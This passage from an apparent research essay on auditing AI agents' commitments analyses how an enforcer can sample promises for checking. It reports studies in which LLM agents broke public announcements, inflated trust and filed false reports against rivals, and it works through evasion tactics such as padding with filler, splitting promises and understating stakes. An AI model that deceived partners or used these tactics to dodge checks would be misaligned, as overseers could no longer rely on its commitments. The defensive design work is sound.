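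*When Agents Lie* offers better evidence on planning. The study tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five, over ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then chose its move. How often each model broke its announcements varied widely from game to game. In single-model groups, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of them in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and 15.3% in one where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%.

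In the settings with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plan. However, in a game where one player must volunteer to accept a lower payoff for the group's benefit, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. The instructions may have encouraged planning, because each agent had to state separately what it intended to do and what it would say in public. The paper warns against using its rates as estimates for deployed systems.

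One result comes close to the use of filler. In the restaurant game, everyone splits the bill equally, so each player does best by ordering the expensive dish. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and then ordering it. Their promises had become perfectly reliable, and their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their orders hadn't changed. This is score inflation, since the agents replaced their difficult promises with easy ones instead of adding easy ones to protect the difficult ones.

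Neither of these studies included an enforcer. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave agents an enforcement system and found that some used it against their competitors. The agents competed for votes on marketing posts, to be the chatbot users preferred, or for fish in a shared lake. Each agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report removed the accused agent from the game.

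Half the agents were "bad", meaning they had been either trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, or instructed to win at any cost. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports, although they had not been trained to misuse reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing an agent that overfished protected the stock for everyone else.

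Ye and Steinhardt got better results by scoring each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best system removed good agents half as often as the simplest one, while removing bad agents at the same rate. An agent could use accurate reports as filler to raise such a score. If the score is just the share of reports that are accurate, an agent with 5 false reports and 5 accurate ones scores 50%, and adding 90 easy, accurate reports would bring it to 95%. Giving false reports extra weight means the agent needs more filler to raise its score that far.

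These experiments make padding by language-model agents plausible, but they don't demonstrate it. None of the agents could reduce the chance of a check on one action by declaring another, because the promise games allowed one announcement per round and the enforcement study had no list of promises. An agent willing to break a promise might also accept the risk of a random check instead of padding the pool.

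### Signs of a padded pool

Without a measured rate of padding, an enforcer has to check its own register for signs of it. The register records how many commitments each agent has declared, how they are worded, when they arrived and, in some schemes, how much the agent has staked on them. The tests below are based on how padding works, and no published trial has measured their accuracy on padded pools.

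#### Comparison with similar agents

Padding changes the mix of a pool as well as its size. In the running example, the original ten commitments have a median stake of 10 points. If the agent adds 90 filler commitments with a stake of 0.1 each, the median falls to 0.1. The enforcer can compare an agent's number of commitments and median stake with those of agents doing similar work. A purchasing agent that declares 100 commitments with a median stake of 0.1 stands out if other purchasing agents of its size declare about ten with a median of 10.

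The enforcer can make the same comparison for difficulty. One rough measure is how often other competent agents break promises of the same kind. If they fail at 5% of deliveries but almost never fail to post a status message, a pool of mainly status messages is unusually easy. An agent's own success rate is less useful, because a very good agent may also keep nearly all of its difficult promises.

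The comparison works only if the other agents are independent and do similar work. If one owner runs most of the agents in a group, it can pad all of them and make padding look typical. Xiong and colleagues found a lopsided group in the ERC-8004 registries on BNB Smart Chain, where two templates accounted for 85.2% of the agents with usable descriptions. An enforcer should therefore compare owners as well as agents. It should also allow for specialists, such as a monitoring agent whose real job is to send a message every hour.

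Repeated wording is another clue, because filler is easiest to produce from a template. Across the three chains, the 50 most common descriptions covered 77.3% of the agents with usable descriptions. The researchers found near-copies by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping texts with very similar numbers, and an enforcer could group commitments the same way. This would catch careless padding, but a language model can easily give every piece of filler a different subject and wording.

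#### Bursts of small commitments

An agent that pads only when it plans a breach will add filler in the same period as the risky commitment. The enforcer can record how many small commitments an agent usually declares and look for a jump when a large one appears. With filler at 0.1 points apiece, the agent in the running example does best by adding 35, so a pool that usually holds 10 commitments would grow to 45.

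Filler is most suspicious when the agent declares it just before the risky commitment, because the agent may already know that it will be tempted. But filler declared afterwards reduces the chance of checking the risky commitment just as much, as long as the pool is still open. The enforcer should therefore count small commitments declared both before and after the large one, until the pool closes.

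An agent can defeat this test by padding in every period, but it then loses points on filler even when it has nothing to hide. If a temptation comes once every T periods, steady padding multiplies the points lost on filler per breach by T. In the example, padding only when tempted breaks even if each piece of filler loses the agent about 0.17 points. At 0.1 points apiece, steady padding would leave the agent worse off even if it were tempted every second period. At 0.01 points, steady padding would still benefit the agent with one temptation in 17 periods. The timing test is therefore most useful when filler loses the agent a noticeable number of points, and it does little when that loss is close to zero.

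#### Effective pool size

A single number can show whether a long list contains much of substance. If s is the stake on each commitment, then

effective pool size = (Σs)²/Σs².

The fraction is the square of the total stake divided by the sum of the squared stakes. It equals the number of commitments if all the stakes are equal, and is close to 1 if one stake dwarfs the rest. Economists use the same calculation on market shares to express how many equal-sized firms a market is equivalent to.

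The agent in the running example has one commitment with a stake of 40 and nine with a stake of 10 each. The stakes add up to 130 and their squares to 2,500, so the effective size is 130²/2,500, or about 6.8. After the agent adds 90 filler commitments with a stake of 0.1 each, the stakes add up to 139 and their squares to 2,500.9, so the effective size is about 7.7. The filler increases the number of commitments tenfold but the effective size by only 14%.

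| Pool | Commitments | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 10 | 6.8 |
| With 90 fillers of stake 0.1 | 100 | 7.7 |
| With 90 fillers of stake 1 | 100 | 18.7 |
| With 90 fillers of stake 10 | 100 | 92.3 |
| One honest commitment of stake 1,000 and 99 of stake 10 | 100 | 3.9 |

An agent can evade this test by raising the stake on its filler. At a stake of 10 apiece, the padded pool has an effective size of 92.3 and doesn't look padded. The agent must put 900 more points at stake, but it is very unlikely to lose them because it is almost certain to keep those promises. The main drawback for the agent is that it can't use the points elsewhere in the meantime. Effective size therefore reveals filler only when the stakes on it are small. An enforcer with good estimates of how difficult each promise is could use those estimates in the formula instead of stakes.

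The last row of the table shows the opposite error, in which an honest agent looks padded. An honest agent with one very large contract and 99 ordinary ones has an effective size of only 3.9, lower than that of the padded pool. The enforcer can therefore learn more from a change in an agent's own usual figures than from a fixed cut-off. A sharp rise in the number of commitments with almost no rise in effective size deserves a closer look.

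#### Why careful agents set off the alarms

A cautious honest agent can fail all of these tests. Like Blank's cautious taxpayers, it may declare every small promise because it fears a penalty for leaving one out. If it has the same ten real commitments as the cheat in the running example and also declares 90 trivial ones, its effective pool size is also 7.7.

Before an important delivery, a careful agent might promise to confirm the address, send a draft invoice, report progress each morning and test the backup system. This burst of small, easy commitments around a large one may look suspicious. The tests will also flag an agent that pads as insurance against accidental failure.

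False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a test is fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are padding to hide a breach, and a test flags 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It flags 45 cheats and 95 others, so only about a third of the flagged agents are cheats. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but the problem arises whenever cheats are rare.

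A flag is therefore better used as a reason to investigate than as grounds for a penalty. The enforcer can check the agent's largest commitments directly, since the careful agent will usually have kept them and the cheat will not. It can also check whether anyone else wanted the small promises. Earlier messages may show that a customer asked for progress reports, for example, much as a memo to a company's directors can reveal the purpose of a tax deal. This evidence is weaker if the customer and the agent have the same owner, who can make up requests as easily as promises.

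## Drawing commitments in proportion to their stake

To act on signs of padding, the enforcer has to decide which small promises are filler, and it will sometimes mistake a careful agent's promises for filler. *Weighted sampling* avoids that decision by making each commitment's chance of selection proportional to a weight. If the weight is the stake, a promise with almost nothing at stake barely lowers the other commitments' chances of selection, whoever declared it and for whatever reason.

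### How the draw works

Let s be the stake on one commitment and S the sum of all the stakes in the closed pool. With k checks, the enforcer sets

selection probability = k × s/S.

In the running example, the risky commitment has a stake of 40 and the other nine have stakes of 10 each, so S is 130. The enforcer still makes two checks, which gives the risky commitment a 62% chance of being checked (2 × 40/130) and each of the others a 15% chance. With equal chances, each of the ten had 20%.

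Suppose the agent adds 90 filler commitments with a stake of 0.1 each. They raise S by 9 points, to 139, and the risky commitment's chance of being drawn falls from 62% to 58%. The agent would then lose 58 points on average by breaking its promise, for a gain of 10. When all commitments had equal chances, the same filler cut the risky one's chance from 20% to 2%.

When a stake is larger than S/k, the formula gives a probability above 1. The enforcer should always check such a commitment and share out the remaining checks among the rest. The whole procedure has four steps:

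1. List the stakes in the closed pool and add them up to get S.
2. Set aside for a certain check any commitment whose stake exceeds S/k. Recalculate S and k for the rest, and repeat until no stake exceeds S/k.
3. Put the remaining commitments in random order and lay their stakes end to end along a line of length S.
4. Pick a random starting point within the first S/k of the line and move along it in steps of S/k. Check every commitment on which the start or a step lands.

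With 130 points and two checks, the steps are 65 points long. A start at 23 selects the commitments that cover points 23 and 88. The risky commitment covers 40 points, so 40 of the 65 possible starts (62%) select it.

The second step matters for a pool with one very large stake, such as the honest agent's pool with one commitment of 1,000 and 99 of 10. S is 1,990 and S/k is 995, so the enforcer always checks the large commitment. The enforcer's other check falls on one of the remaining 99, each with a 1 in 99 chance.

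The random order in the third step also stops the agent from arranging its commitments to avoid checks. Suppose there are four commitments with stakes of 40 points each, two of them risky, and two checks, so the interval between selections is 80 points. If the agent could put its risky commitments first and third, any start that missed one would miss both, and the enforcer would catch at least one only half the time. With a random order, the enforcer catches at least one 83% of the time. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* requires Australian auditors who select items at regular intervals to rule out such patterns.

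The simpler method of drawing one commitment in proportion to its stake, then drawing the second from the rest in the same way, gives the wrong chances. In the original pool, the risky commitment would have only a 54% chance of being drawn.

### Monetary unit sampling

Financial auditors have long used the same method, which they call *monetary unit sampling*, because a company's accounts often contain a few large invoices and many small ones. The auditor draws individual dollars from the accounts and examines whichever invoices contain them. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to be examined as one for $100.

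The *Financial Audit Manual* for US federal agencies (GAO, 2026) contrasts this with simple random sampling, where every item has the same chance of selection regardless of size. The manual also allows auditors to examine all the largest items, such as every inventory item worth more than $10 million, and sample the rest. AUASB's reason for concentrating on large items is that they may contain the largest overstatements.

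For some purposes, GAO prefers to give every item an equal chance of selection. When auditors test whether staff followed a procedure, such as approving each invoice before payment, they ignore the dollar amounts because they want to know how often staff failed to follow it. Equal chances also suit an enforcer that wants to estimate the share of promises an agent keeps. In a stake-weighted sample, the unadjusted share would mostly reflect the high-stakes promises, so the enforcer would have to correct for each promise's chance of selection. Stake weighting is better suited to deterring high-stakes breaches.

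The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) allows the method in a system that looks much like a declared pool. Countries that spend money from certain EU funds declare their expenditure, and national audit authorities examine a sample of the projects, drawn either by value or with equal chances. An authority that draws by value must audit every item larger than the sampling step, and it recalculates the step for the others. For some programmes it may limit the sample to 50 items, which amounts to a fixed check budget.

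Suppose a programme declares €500 million across 500 projects, and the authority checks 50 of them. A €2 million project has a 20% chance of being checked if projects are drawn in proportion to their value, and a 10% chance if all projects are equally likely to be drawn. If the programme declared another 1,000 projects of €1,000 each and the authority still checked 50, the project's chance would fall to 19.96% in the draw by value and to 3.3% in the equal draw.

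The European Commission keeps items with zero or negative expenditure out of the population it samples. When commitments are drawn in proportion to their stake, one with no stake is never drawn, so an agent could break it without risking a random check. The enforcer should either refuse such commitments or give no credit for them.

### Filler with a real stake

An agent can still dilute a stake-weighted draw by giving its filler commitments high stakes. The same dilution occurs in auditing. According to AUASB, the number of items in a large population hardly affects how many the auditor needs to examine. Under monetary unit sampling, however, a larger total value requires a larger sample, unless the auditor accepts a proportionally larger error.

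In the running example, the breach becomes profitable when the risky commitment's chance of selection, 2 × 40/S, falls below 10%, which happens when the total stake S is above 800. To get there, the agent needs at least 670 points of filler stake, which means 6,700 commitments at 0.1 points each or 67 at 10 points each. With 90 fillers of stake 10, the chance falls to 7.8%.

The agent keeps these promises, so it loses only the use of the points. If F is the total stake on filler, and having one point locked up for a period loses the agent r points, its expected profit from padding and then breaking the risky commitment is

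g − ksL/(S + F) − rF,

where S is the total before padding. This has the same form as the earlier profit formula, with total stake in place of the number of commitments. The break-even value of r is about 0.0034, or 0.34% of the stake per period.

That is a low barrier for an agent with plenty of spare capital. If capital costs 5% a year and each period lasts a week, locking up a point for one period costs the agent about 0.1% of its value. The best padding would then earn the agent about 4.5 points but require about 2,700 points of filler stake, 21 times what it normally puts up. If each period lasts a month, the cost rises to about 0.4% and padding is unprofitable. Stake weighting therefore works best where capital is scarce or where the enforcer holds stakes for a long time. An agent that can raise fewer than 670 extra points can't make the breach profitable by padding.

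Agents with the capital would do better to split it among many filler commitments. A single filler with a stake of 1,000 is certain to be checked, which leaves only the other check for the original ten commitments and gives the risky one a 31% chance of being checked. Splitting the same 1,000 points among 100 fillers would lower that chance to 7%.

### Why the weight must be proportional

A designer might want to weight commitments by a different function of the stake. Using the square root would keep small commitments from going almost unchecked beside a very large one. Using the square would direct even more checks at the largest commitments. But both let the agent avoid checks by changing how it divides its business into commitments.

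The table gives the expected number of checks that fall on the risky business in the running example. In the last column, the agent has split its 40-point promise into 40 promises of 1 point each, for example by making a separate promise to deliver each of 40 boxes.

| Weight | Original pool | 90 fillers of stake 0.1 added | 90 fillers of stake 10 added | Risky promise split into 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
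| Equal chances | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Square root of stake | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.17 |
| Stake | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Square of stake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Weighting commitments by the square root of their stake gives tiny ones too much weight. Ninety fillers with a combined stake of only 9 points reduce the risky commitment's chance of being drawn from 36% to 20%. Dividing the same 9 points among 900 fillers lowers the chance to 10%, and using 9,000 fillers lowers it to 4%. If commitments are weighted by the stake itself, the chance is 58% in all three cases.

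Weighting each promise by the square of its stake resists filler best, even filler with a stake of 10. But it lets an agent reduce checks by splitting its risky promise into smaller ones. The original promise was certain to be checked, while the 40 small promises that replace it together receive only 0.09 checks on average. If the weight is the stake itself, splitting doesn't change the expected number of checks, because the smaller stakes add up to the original one.

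#### Proportional rewards in Bitcoin

The mathematics of splitting and merging comes from a study of Bitcoin. Bitcoin's miners run computers that guess at the solution to a puzzle, and the first to solve it receives a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the computing power. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, looked for reward rules under which miners gain nothing by dividing their power among false accounts or by pooling it with others. They proved that the proportional rule is the only one that meets both conditions while also treating all accounts alike, paying out the whole reward and never charging a miner. The proof uses a weak version of the pooling condition and assumes that miners care only about their average reward.

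Splitting rewards in proportion to the square of each miner's computing power makes false accounts useless but encourages miners to pool. Using the square root instead discourages pooling but makes false accounts profitable.

An agent that wants to avoid checks has the opposite incentives. Squared weights encourage it to split its risky commitments. With square roots, it gains by merging its risky commitments and splitting its filler. Under the proportional rule, neither splitting nor merging changes the average number of checks on its risky business, as long as the total stake stays the same.

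For a single check, no other rule has this property. If we cut every commitment into one-point pieces, the S pieces are identical, so each has a 1/S chance of being drawn. If cutting a commitment must leave its total chance unchanged, a commitment with s points must have had the combined chance of its s pieces, which is s/S. Cutting the other commitments doesn't affect this result, because their total chance also stays the same and all the chances add up to 1.

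False identities don't help the agent, for the same reason. If the enforcer draws from one common pool, only the stakes affect the odds of selection, so the agent gets the same number of checks on average whether it declares its commitments through one account or fifty.

#### What splitting can still achieve

Splitting can still reduce the penalty. Suppose the enforcer's penalty shrinks with the stake, so that each of the 40 small promises carries a loss of 2.5 points instead of 100. The enforcer checks 0.62 of them on average, so an agent that breaks all 40 can expect to lose about 1.5 points and gains 10. Splitting the promise into seven pieces would already be enough to make the breach profitable.

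The enforcer can prevent this by checking the rest of a deal as soon as it finds one broken part. AUASB describes a similar step in auditing. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may test every item with that feature, since the errors may be intentional. In the example, the enforcer would find at least one of the 40 broken promises about 52% of the time. If it then checked the others and imposed the full 100 points, the agent would lose about 52 points on average. The enforcer does the extra work only after finding a breach.

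A cautious agent might also split its commitments to make its losses more predictable. Chen and colleagues found that if miners dislike risk, no random rule that pays anything passes both of their tests. They could avoid this problem by dividing each reward among the miners in fixed shares, but an enforcer cannot divide a check among commitments.

### Unequal items in nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses equal chances to inspect nuclear material, and its experience shows what happens when the items differ in size. Its inspectors check a sample of the containers that a plant has declared, to find out whether anyone has removed material from them. IAEA (1982), in a technical manual on statistical methods, gives the number of containers to check as

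n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and d is the number of containers that someone would have to empty to obtain a set amount of material, the *goal quantity*. If inspectors check n containers and every check is perfect, they miss all d emptied ones with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d, the same approximation that Huber applied to satellites. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. Someone would have to empty 75 of them to obtain 1,500 kg, and inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing this need to check 470.

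The manual calculates d from the average content of a container, as if every container held the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989) observed in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that the amounts generally differ to some extent.

For example, suppose there are 100 containers of 2 kg each, the goal quantity is 8 kg and β is 10%. Someone would have to empty four containers to divert that much, so the formula gives 44 checks, which would detect the diversion 91% of the time.

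Adding 100 containers of 0.02 kg each lowers the average to 1.01 kg, so the formula assumes that a diverter would have to empty about eight containers, and it requires 51 checks out of 200. But a diverter can still get 8 kg from four large containers, and the chance of detecting this falls to about 70%, even though the inspectors make seven more checks. With 1,000 small containers instead of 100, the formula requires 62 checks, and the chance of detection is only 21%.

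The trouble comes from using an average when the diverter can choose the largest containers, not from the approximation in the formula. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that an exact calculation never reduces the sample by more than three in cases relevant to nuclear inspection. In the example with 100 equal containers, both calculations give 44.

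IAEA researchers have studied this weakness. Jaech and Donoho worked out how to change the sample size when weights vary, assuming a particular diversion strategy. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, modelled a diverter who takes everything from as few containers as possible. When weights vary at random, the number of containers he needs also varies, so they calculated the expected number of checks and the resulting chance of selection.

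#### Separate groups

Inspectors can solve the problem in the example by sorting the containers into groups of similar size, called *strata*, and drawing a separate sample from each. The 100 large containers again need 44 checks. The small ones hold only 2 kg in total, so nobody could reach the goal quantity from them alone, and the formula gives a sample of just one. The total is 45 checks, six fewer than for the mixed population, and the chance of catching someone who empties four large containers is back to 91%. Drawing 44 containers with probability proportional to their weight would work about as well.

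Someone might take a little from each stratum to stay below the level that the inspectors planned for. The IAEA manual shows why this gains him nothing in the simplest case. If he takes a fraction f of the goal quantity from one stratum, his chance of escaping detection there is β^f, where β is the accepted miss rate. His chance of escaping detection everywhere is the product of these chances, which equals β because the fractions add up to 1. In the manual's example of a plant with seven strata and a β of 5%, three different ways of spreading the diversion go undetected between 4.3% and 4.9% of the time.

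More realistic assumptions weaken the result. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, allows for measurement error and for a diverter who takes only part of a container's contents. In its example of a uranium enrichment plant, which uses invented but typical figures, a diverter limited to one stratum faces at least a 13.2% chance of detection. He can lower this to 11.2% by combining strata. His best plan is to take nearly everything from one 60 kg cylinder of enriched uranium, so he need not tamper with a second, and to make up the rest from depleted uranium. In a plutonium example, combining strata lowers the minimum chance of detection from 90.8% to 84.6%. Both drops are much smaller than the drop from 91% to 21% caused by mixing large and small containers.

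An enforcer of agents' commitments could also divide them into strata by stake. In the running example, it might reserve one check for commitments with a stake of 20 or more and use the other for the rest. It would then always check the risky commitment, and filler with small stakes could dilute only the lower group. However, if the agent declared a stake of 19.9, the risky commitment would fall into the lower group. Even if the enforcer used both checks on that group, 90 pieces of filler would reduce the commitment's chance of being checked to 2%.

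A stake-weighted draw has no such boundary. At a stake of 19.9, the risky commitment's chance would be 36% before padding and 33% after the agent added 90 fillers of stake 0.1. But strata are less sensitive to small errors in the stake, since a stake of 38 instead of 40 leaves the commitment in the same group with the same chance.

### Understated stakes

The main weakness of stake weighting is that the agent may declare too small a stake and so receive fewer checks. Bitcoin has no equivalent problem, because a miner that contributes less computing power earns a smaller reward.

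If the agent in the running example declares a stake of 10 for its risky commitment instead of 40, all ten stakes are the same and the chance of a check falls from 62% to 20%. Its loss if caught also falls by 30 points, to 70, so it would lose 14 points on average by breaking its promise, which is still more than the 10 it would gain. But if it declares a stake of less than about 7.2 points, its average loss is smaller than its gain even without any filler.

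Auditors face the same difficulty. An invoice entered at a tenth of its true value is a tenth as likely to be selected, and one missing from the accounts can't be selected at all. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, part of the documentation for a commercial audit program, recommends the method for accounts where overstatements are more likely than understatements.

To find missing entries, auditors start from a different list. In GAO's example, the auditor selects shipments from a shipping log and checks whether the company recorded the revenue from them. An enforcer could draw transactions from partners' orders or payment records, in proportion to the amounts shown there, and compare each with the stake the agent declared. Neither filler nor an understated stake would lower a transaction's chance of selection. But the enforcer needs records that the agent doesn't control, and each comparison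 takes time the enforcer could have spent on an ordinary check.

#### Limiting credit and compensation

A less expensive remedy is to make small stakes unattractive. The enforcer can use an agent's declared stake as the cap on both the credit the agent earns for keeping a promise and the compensation its partner receives if the agent breaks it.

Because compensation is limited to the declared stake, the partner has a reason to object if the agent declares too little. Suppose the partner in the running example would lose 40 points if the agent broke its promise, and can't detect the breach itself. With a declared stake of 40, the enforcer finds the breach 62% of the time and the partner receives 40 points, an average of about 25 per breach. With a declared stake of 10, the enforcer finds it 20% of the time and the partner receives 10 points, an average of 2. The partner would be sensible to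 refuse the lower stake or demand a much better price.

The limit on credit gives the agent a direct reason to declare the true stake, but only if the credit is valuable enough. An agent that declares almost nothing will almost certainly escape a check, gain 10 points from the breach and give up the credit for a 40-point promise. Honesty is the better choice only if that credit is worth at least 10 points, or 0.25 for each point of stake. More generally, the credit per point of stake has to be at least g/s, where g is the temptation and s is the true stake.

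Neither limit works in every case:

- If the partner and the agent have the same owner, the partner won't insist on a proper stake. Nor will a partner that doesn't know what the promise is worth.
- The people harmed by a breach may have no part in the deal. A customer has little reason to demand a high stake on a promise to protect someone else's data.
- An agent that its owner plans to retire next month has no use for credit, although the limit on compensation may still affect it.
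- The agent may gain far more from a breach than the deal is worth. A bookkeeping job worth 10 points could give it access to bank details that it can sell for 1,000. The stake of 10 is accurate and the partner is satisfied with it, but the chance of a check is much too low.

High credit also makes padding worthwhile for agents with nothing to hide. At 0.25 points of credit per point of stake, an easy promise with a stake of 10 earns the agent 2.5 points, and the agent gives up only the use of the 10 points for one period. The enforcer can avoid this only by giving less credit for easy promises, which means estimating how difficult each promise is.

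## Drawing commitments in proportion to their difficulty or temptation

Stake weighting can send checks to the wrong commitments, because an agent can put a large stake on a promise it has no wish to break. An enforcer can avoid this by basing the chance of checking each commitment on how tempted the agent is to break it. Filler then gets almost no checks, however large its stake. But agents don't declare how tempted they are, so the enforcer has to estimate it.

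### The least checking that deters a breach

Breaking a commitment stops paying once its selection probability reaches g/L, the gain divided by the loss if caught. For the risky commitment in the running example, this is 10/100, or 10%. Suppose the agent would gain 1 point by breaking any one of the nine ordinary commitments and would lose 25 if caught. Each of those needs a 4% chance of a check, so the whole pool needs

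0.10 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.46 checks per period.

An agent gains nothing by breaking filler, so the total stays at 0.46 however much filler it adds. If every commitment were equally likely to be drawn, the enforcer would need one check per period to give the risky commitment a 10% chance of being drawn from the original pool, and ten checks if the agent padded the pool to 100.

To make 0.46 checks per period on average, the enforcer can lay the ten required chances end to end as segments along a line of length 1 and pick a random point on the line. The point lands in some commitment's segment 46% of the time, and the enforcer checks that commitment; otherwise it checks nothing.

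An enforcer that can make two checks has a wide safety margin. If it draws in proportion to g/L, the risky commitment has a 43% chance of being checked and each ordinary one has a 17% chance. Even if it estimated the risky commitment's temptation at 2 points instead of 10, that commitment's chance would stay just above 10%.

Using the whole budget punishes honest agents more often if checks sometimes find a breach where there is none. If 2% of checks make this mistake, two checks per period would punish an honest agent about once every 25 periods, compared with once every 109 periods at 0.46 checks per period. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that once checks are frequent enough to deter cheating, extra checks only harm honest people.

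One paper studies a lender that scores applicants partly on claims that are easy to fake. In its example, a rejected applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which costs him 0.6, or by inflating his assets, which costs 0.2. If the lender catches him inflating them, he loses another 2. Faking saves him 0.4, so the lender must check asset claims at least 20% of the time (0.4/2) to remove his incentive to fake rather than earn the credential.

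The same applicant could inflate his income instead, at a cost of 0.3. If the lender checked only assets, he would do that, so the lender must also check income claims at least 15% of the time. An agent may similarly be able to make the same gain by breaking any one of several promises, and the enforcer then has to check each of them often enough to deter it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when many such alternatives overlap and the number of checks is capped, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

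Drawing in proportion to g/L also stops being the best plan when the budget is too small. Suppose 20 commitments each need a 10% chance of being checked to deter a breach, but the enforcer can afford only one check. Drawing evenly from all 20 gives each a 5% chance and deters no breaches. If the enforcer draws from only ten, each of those has a 10% chance and the agent is deterred from breaking them. The enforcer would sensibly choose the ten whose breach would do the most harm.

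For some commitments, no amount of checking is enough. If the bookkeeping agent could sell bank details for 1,000 points but would lose only 100 when caught, the required probability of a check, g/L, would be 10, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The enforcer then has to raise the penalty or deny the agent access to the bank details.

### When the chance of a check depends on the claim

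In the running example, the enforcer already knows how tempting each commitment is. Economists have studied a harder case, in which the inspector knows only what the person under inspection claims to deserve. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes a home exam on which students report their own scores. The teacher can find out a student's true score with a supervised retest, but she wants to retest as few students as possible.

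Scores run from 0 to 1. The teacher chooses a cutoff γ, and the lowest grade she may give a cheat is −ξ. A student who reports a score t above the cutoff faces a retest with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

A student who reports t > γ receives t as his grade unless a retest contradicts his report, in which case he receives −ξ. Students who report γ or less are never retested and all receive γ.

This is the g/L rule again. A false report of t gains t − γ over the grade that anyone can have without a retest. If the teacher discovers the lie, the student loses the grade t and a further ξ. His average grade from lying is therefore

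t − (t − γ)/(t + ξ) × (t + ξ) = γ,

whichever score he invents. Honesty gives him either γ or his true score, whichever is higher, so he can't do better by lying. This holds whatever the other students report.

With γ = 0.2 and ξ = 1, the rule gives these results:

| Reported score | Chance of a retest | Grade without a retest | Average grade if the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
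| 0.3 | 8% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher retests about 19% of students. But she gives the weakest students higher grades than they earned, which raises the average grade by 0.02. Lowering the cutoff to zero would remove this error but increase the retest rate to 31%.

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule offers a better trade-off, provided that honesty is always a best reply, no honest student gets less than his true score and no grade is below −ξ. The proof takes any rule that meets these conditions and considers the most a liar could expect. Every honest student must receive at least that amount, or he would lie too, which sets a minimum for the overgrading. Each report also needs a minimum chance of a retest to keep liars from expecting more than that amount.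 The cutoff rule with γ equal to that amount meets both minimums exactly.

The teacher can apply the rule without knowing how scores are distributed, but she needs the distribution to predict how many retests she will make. Using the distribution of US college admission test scores in 2022, the researchers calculate that retesting 20% of students would keep average overgrading below 5%, even if the harshest penalty were a grade of zero.

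An enforcer could apply a similar rule to the credit agents claim for keeping promises. An agent that claimed 0.8 points for a difficult promise would face a much higher chance of a check than one that claimed 0.01 for a status message. However, each student in the model submits only one report, while an agent can make as many claims as it likes. With a cutoff of 0.2, an agent could earn 0.2 points for each piece of filler without a check, or 10 points for 50 pieces.

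For separate commitments, the cutoff therefore has to be zero. The enforcer would then have a 44% chance of checking each claim of 0.8 and a 1% chance of checking each claim of 0.01, whatever else was in the pool. Ninety claims of 0.01 would add about 0.9 checks on average, so a very large pool could still exhaust the enforcer's budget.

### A cutoff with a fixed number of audits

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, set a strict limit on the number of audits. In one example, a regulator gives free carbon permits to n firms and can audit only k of them. Each firm wants as many permits as it can get, but the right number depends on the firm's cost of cutting emissions, which only the firm knows.

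Their best scheme also has a cutoff. A firm that asks for less than the cutoff receives the cutoff amount and is never audited. Above it, the chance of an audit rises with the request. An audited firm gets everything it asked for if it told the truth and nothing if it lied. To make up for the shortage of audits, the regulator gives many of the unaudited firms less than they requested. If θ is the cutoff and Q the chance of an audit, an unaudited firm in this group receives

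θ/(1 − Q).

A liar receives this only if it is not audited, which happens with probability 1 − Q, so it gets θ on average from any false request.

The paper works out a case with two firms and one audit, in which the right amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the regulator measures its losses from giving the wrong amount in a particular way. The cutoff is about 0.16. A firm that asks for 0.5 has a 59% chance of being audited. It receives 0.5 if the audit confirms its request and about 0.39 if there is no audit, so an honest firm does better when audited.

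An enforcer with too few checks could borrow this idea and give less credit for unchecked promises, so that an agent who claimed too much for a promise would gain less by escaping a check. But Brzustowski and Erlanson allow each firm only one request. If a firm could file a hundred, it would collect the cutoff amount a hundred times, and its large requests would compete with everyone else's for the same k audits. Their scheme makes good use of a fixed number of audits but doesn't prevent padding.

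### One check for many claims

An agent with a long list of claims is closer to the job candidate in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019). The candidate has a mathematics skill x and a coding skill y, and wants the employer to think x + y is as high as possible. The employer has time to test only one skill but can still learn the level of both.

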